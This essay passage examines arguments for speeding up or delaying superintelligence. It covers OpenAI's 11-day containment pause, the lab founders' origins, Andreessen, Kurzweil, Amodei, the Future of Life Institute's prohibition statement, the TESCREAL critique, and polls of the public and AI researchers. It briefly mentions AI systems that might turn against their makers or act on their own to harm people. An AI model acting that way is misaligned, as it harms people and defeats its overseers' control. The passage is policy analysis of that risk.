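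So a leading company can stop its most important work without a law, a treaty or a promise from its rivals, and use the time to fix particular problems. This is good evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. It also fits Bostrom's advice to pause when there is a real system to study and specific work to do.

But the pause lasted only 11 days, about 3% of a year, and OpenAI itself chose when to end it. Better containment is also an easier goal than alignment, because engineers can check whether a model is connected to the internet much more easily than they can tell what it would do with a connection. The pause also didn't test what happens when a company gives up its lead, because 11 days make little difference when a rival needs months to catch up. Even so, OpenAI described the decision as having a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety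 checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the website ai-today.org.

The pause shows even less about coordinated slowing, because no rival had agreed to stop at the same time, no government had to enforce anything, and nobody had to check whether a Chinese company was training in secret. OpenAI doesn't treat its example as enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading companies, together with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier.

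## Who argues for speed and who for delay today

OpenAI now wants governments to help slow AI down, but it partly owes its existence to Yudkowsky, who once wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when few investors took it seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. By then Yudkowsky had spent most of two decades warning people that AGI could kill them.

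### From the mailing list to the laboratories

The Singularity Institute got its first money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. In 2006 it began holding an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author on the measure of universal intelligence, spoke there in 2010, and so did Demis Hassabis. They pitched Thiel their plan for DeepMind, a company that would build general intelligence, and he became one of its first investors. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had alarmed several of them. In 2021 Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic, partly because they wanted more attention to safety.

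Founders of all three companies took the danger seriously. They reasoned roughly that somebody was going to build AGI anyway, so it had better be them. Yudkowsky's old argument about the superweapon had the same form, with nanotechnology as the threat instead of a careless competitor. But each company founded for this reason adds a competitor, which gives the next group of worried people a reason to found their own.

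The Singularity Institute came to favor delay. In December 2012 it sold its name and the Singularity Summit to the optimists at Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2023 its leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction. In January 2024 they announced that they would put policy and public communication first and seek an international halt to that development.

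### Andreessen, Kurzweil and the White House

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, bluntly states the argument from mercy in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He argues that because AI can save lives, slowing it leads to deaths, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder". He also wants the human population to grow to 50 billion or more and eventually settle other planets. His list of "patron saints" includes Kurzweil and, under their online names, Verdon and Bayeslord, the founders of effective accelerationism.

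Andreessen leaves out the other half of the old argument because he doesn't believe in the danger. His manifesto lists "existential risk" among enemy ideas. *Why AI Will Save the World*, published earlier the same year, describes AI as code that people own and control, and dismisses the fear that it will decide to kill us as superstition. If he is right, waiting makes no one safer and every delay is a loss. But his conclusion depends almost entirely on that premise, which has been harder to defend since the attack on Hugging Face.

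The charge of murder also applies too broadly. Anyone who spends money on something other than saving lives, as most venture capitalists do, lets people die whom the money could have saved. And if blocking a life-saving machine is murder, hurrying the launch of a machine that kills people presumably is too, so calling delay murder doesn't help us decide whether delay or haste is riskier.

Kurzweil is less dismissive. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to his 2005 book, he keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He expects that by about 2030, medicine will add more than a year to the remaining life expectancy of the most health-conscious people each year. He was 76 when the book came out, and on Bostrom's analysis, people that age have good reason to want speed. But he devotes a chapter to the dangers, and thinks people have a duty to reduce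 them while pursuing the benefits.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Kurzweil refused to sign it. He thought the criterion for which models to pause was too vague, that anyone who paused might fall behind those who didn't, and that medicine and other fields needed the progress.

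Much of his optimism comes from expecting people to merge with AI. He thinks tiny machines in the brain will connect it to computers in the 2030s, so the superintelligence will include us and we will have less reason to fear it. This argument depends on the merger coming no later than superintelligence. The AI Futures Project thinks machines may well beat the top human experts at virtually everything before 2028, years before the merger he expects.

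In politics, competition has largely replaced mercy as the reason for speed. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety. Later that year Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates friendly to the industry. By October 2026 even the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump was resisting these calls because he feared China would gain an advantage.

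This again resembles the argument of 1999, when Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to arrive before a different technology that he considered more dangerous. Trump, however, wants American AI to arrive before Chinese AI. Because both are the same technology, coming first helps only if the winner can control it.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei belongs to neither camp. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. He estimates that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. In that time they might prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

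Amodei settles on a factor of ten, rather than a thousand, because he thinks other things soon limit what extra intelligence can do. Cells take time to grow, some of the necessary data doesn't exist yet, and patients have to enrol in clinical trials. He accepts something like Good's machine but rejects the idea that it would transform the world in days, for reasons close to Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. Delay would still do great harm on his view, since a one-year delay would put off the whole decade of cures by a year.

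In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei worries that AI systems might turn against their makers, that individuals might use them to make biological weapons, that a government or company might use them to seize power, and that most people might lose their economic value. He still thinks that nobody can stop AI or even slow it substantially, because if one company stopped, others would continue, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. He proposes denying those states advanced chips so that democracies can use their lead to be more careful.

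That same month, he and Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum that they would favour a slower pace, but they worried about whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). By September he was arguing for pacing.

Amodei shares most of the original Singularitarian argument. He believes that AI could save lives, that delaying it means more deaths, and that someone will build it whatever any one company does. But he rejects the claim that waiting changes nothing. Between January and September he changed his mind mainly about what is politically possible, while his hopes for the technology stayed much the same. His critics can point out that in every version of his view, Anthropic should keep building, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully but doesn't refute them.

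### Extinction, consent and the ideal itself

The best-known call for delay is a statement that the Future of Life Institute published on October 22, 2025. Its signatories, who agree on little else, include Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). They want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most of the public supports it, which the statement calls "strong public buy-in", and there is also a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and people will stay in control. By June 2026 the institute had counted about 134,000 signatures.

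If researchers solved alignment tomorrow, and everyone could see that they had, people who want delay would disagree about what to do next.

Those who mainly fear extinction would go ahead once the technology was safe. Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, describes the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. With those measures in place, he would have few objections left. Yudkowsky and Soares are also in this group, as is the AI Futures Project, which proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

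Some people would build superintelligence only with public consent, since even a safe one would be an imposition if most people had rejected it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, who complains that no developer has asked humanity whether this is acceptable. Haggstrom's demand is stricter and requires the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

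A third group would refuse even then, because they reject the goal. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need for superintelligence, and former Irish president Mary Robinson thinks the pursuit of it threatens the foundations of our common humanity. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls it immoral and "completely unnecessary". Most of them want controllable AI tools that cure diseases and solve other practical problems. If such tools can deliver most of the cures, superintelligence would save far fewer lives and we would have much less reason to hurry, but nobody knows how much they can do. A tool good enough to plan and run its own medical research would be quite close to the superintelligence this group wants to avoid.

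The signatories disagree about whether they have asked for a ban. Russell says they have not, nor for a moratorium in the usual sense, while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls the proposal a global ban. The answer depends on whether anyone can meet the conditions. The proposal amounts to a permanent prohibition for someone who expects scientists never to agree, but only a ten-year delay for someone who expects a consensus by then.

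The statement also doesn't put numbers on "broad" or "strong". One of the planners in Binder's model might launch at a 2% risk of catastrophe, but many scientists would hesitate to say that a machine with that risk "will be" safe. Hardin also defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the usual "virtually all". Under that definition, the prohibition might apply sooner than some signatories expect.

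### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to much of this debate, including the side that warns of extinction. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group together transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, modern cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe. Rationalists here are the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to find how to do the most good with their time and money, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

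Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people, funders and origins in early 20th-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres say that both those who promise an AI paradise and those who warn of an AI apocalypse treat AGI as the most important thing in the world. They argue that this focus attracts money and talent to a few companies, excuses them for building systems that have no defined purpose and that nobody can properly test, and distracts from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and environmental damage.

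They are largely right about the shared roots. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, More and den Otter argued with one another on the same mailing list, and the laboratories grew partly out of that circle. They are also right about power in the case of the founders who warned about AGI and then raised billions of dollars to build it.

The usual reply is that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about almost everything that matters here. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, objects that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as one monolithic movement. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong says he has never met a cosmist, though the acronym groups him with them. There is at least one, since Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. Belonging to the "bundle" also does not show whether someone wants AI to go faster or slower. Andreessen treats existential risk as an enemy idea, while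 Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would end the business plans of the companies Andreessen invests in.

Gebru and Torres can answer that the two camps help each other, since warning that AI could end the world also makes it look powerful. That may have been true when the companies were first raising money, but it is much less convincing as a claim about people who now ask governments to shut down those companies' largest projects.

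The history of eugenics gives us a reason to ask who decides which minds count as better, a question the young Yudkowsky didn't address when he was ready to share the Shiva-Singularity. It doesn't show that any of the arguments about timing are wrong, because an argument with bad origins can still be correct. The critics and many of their targets now recommend similar things. Gebru and Torres want AI systems with a defined purpose that engineers can test. The Future of Life Institute, which has long had ties to effective altruism, asks for controllable tools that solve specific problems.

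### What the public wants

Both sides like to speak for the public, so opinion polls are relevant here. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarizes the most recent large poll on the pace of AI development, conducted by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents a poll that the Future of Life Institute released shortly before its statement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest survey of AI researchers that includes a question on pace. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put a similar question to a much smaller group.

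| Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,140 US adults, September 2026 (Labow) | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | How should superhuman AI be developed? | Never 30%, only once it is confirmed safe and controllable about 34%, through normal business or as fast as possible 16% |
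| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | What rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make you most optimistic for humanity's future? | Slower 35%, current speed 27%, faster 39% |
| 111 AI experts, published February 2025 (Field) | When should we build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible? | Little consensus within or between groups |

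In AP-NORC's poll, 64% of adults think AI is developing too quickly. In the institute's poll, 64% think superhuman AI should never exist or should wait until someone has shown it to be safe, and the same share support an immediate pause on advanced AI until then.

The 64% figure is weaker evidence of support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute than it seems. Nearly half of that group never want superhuman AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own. The two sides could vote for the same treaty this year but disagree once someone solved alignment.

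The answers to the institute's poll also depend on what people had just read. According to the pollster's report, Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of superhuman AI. They read that companies intend to build it, that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks". The description wasn't one-sided, since it also included supporters' expectations of enormous benefits. But few people have firm opinions on this subject, and some may have formed theirs during the poll.

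In one survey, 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause in AI development, and at least as many supported regulating AI "like software", although governments regulate most software lightly. At least 28% must therefore have supported both. Many people seem to want something done about AI without having chosen between a pause and ordinary rules.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went well beyond the data when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence and that experts want to ban it. The 95% is everyone except the 5% who want superhuman AI as quickly as possible, so it includes people who were unsure and about 11% who would leave it to normal business processes. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the institute, also overstate the evidence when they write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64%. That poll dates from May 2023 and found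 that 61% of Americans thought AI threatens humanity's future, which someone can think without wanting to prohibit superintelligence.

In the institute's poll, 58% of respondents said that ending disease, ageing and death is a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% said that the possible extinction of humanity is a good reason not to. Nearly as many, 65%, saw the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology as a good reason not to develop it. Most respondents therefore accept the Singularitarian claim that a great deal of good is at stake, but are unwilling to accept the risk under present conditions.

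AP-NORC's result is better evidence that Americans want a slower pace, because the question was simple and the centre doesn't campaign for a pause. But "too quickly" can cover many worries. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He might be content with slower adoption, even without limits on research.

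In another September 2026 poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But they wanted to slow development rather than stop it, which is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a prohibition.

The polls are much worse for people who want speed than for those who want delay. Only 8% of Americans think AI is developing too slowly, and even among Republicans 54% think it is going too fast. Slightly fewer than half of adults consider competition with China a very important goal of AI policy, although it is the president's main reason for not slowing down. Supporters of speed can point out that people keep using the technology, and in the institute's poll 46% used AI tools at least weekly, but using a chatbot doesn't imply support for building superintelligence. Andreessen could also say that the public is wrong about the danger,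 which is possible, but he can't claim to speak for most people.

No one can claim to speak for humanity on the basis of these figures, because the polls of the public surveyed only people in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

### What AI researchers want

Tegmark's claim that experts want to ban superintelligence doesn't match the surveys. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of progress would be best, slightly more wanted it faster than slower, with 16% choosing "much faster" and 5% "much slower". Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they weren't choosing speed for fear that a rival would overtake them.

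In the same survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 70% wanted society to give more priority to safety research. Many apparently wanted more work on safety but did not want slower progress.

Those answers date from 2023, when the median respondent estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Slightly faster progress is less frightening when the danger seems 24 years away. Since then, AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and in August 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for pacing. The signatories were self-selected, so their colleagues' views are unknown, but it would be surprising if a new survey gave the same result.

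Researchers divide differently over a halt. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes a survey in which a notable minority wanted to stop AGI research until people can fully control such systems, while most either opposed this or thought nobody could enforce it. These two objections are very different, because someone who thinks a halt is unenforceable might welcome one if inspectors could verify compliance.

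Field's survey is too small to show what AI experts as a whole want. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers. Those researchers mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while around a third of industry respondents wanted rapid development.

Field's survey offers some evidence about why experts disagree. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The average was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Only 17% of all respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Those in industry agreed with this less than academics or safety researchers did, with an average rating of 1.9.
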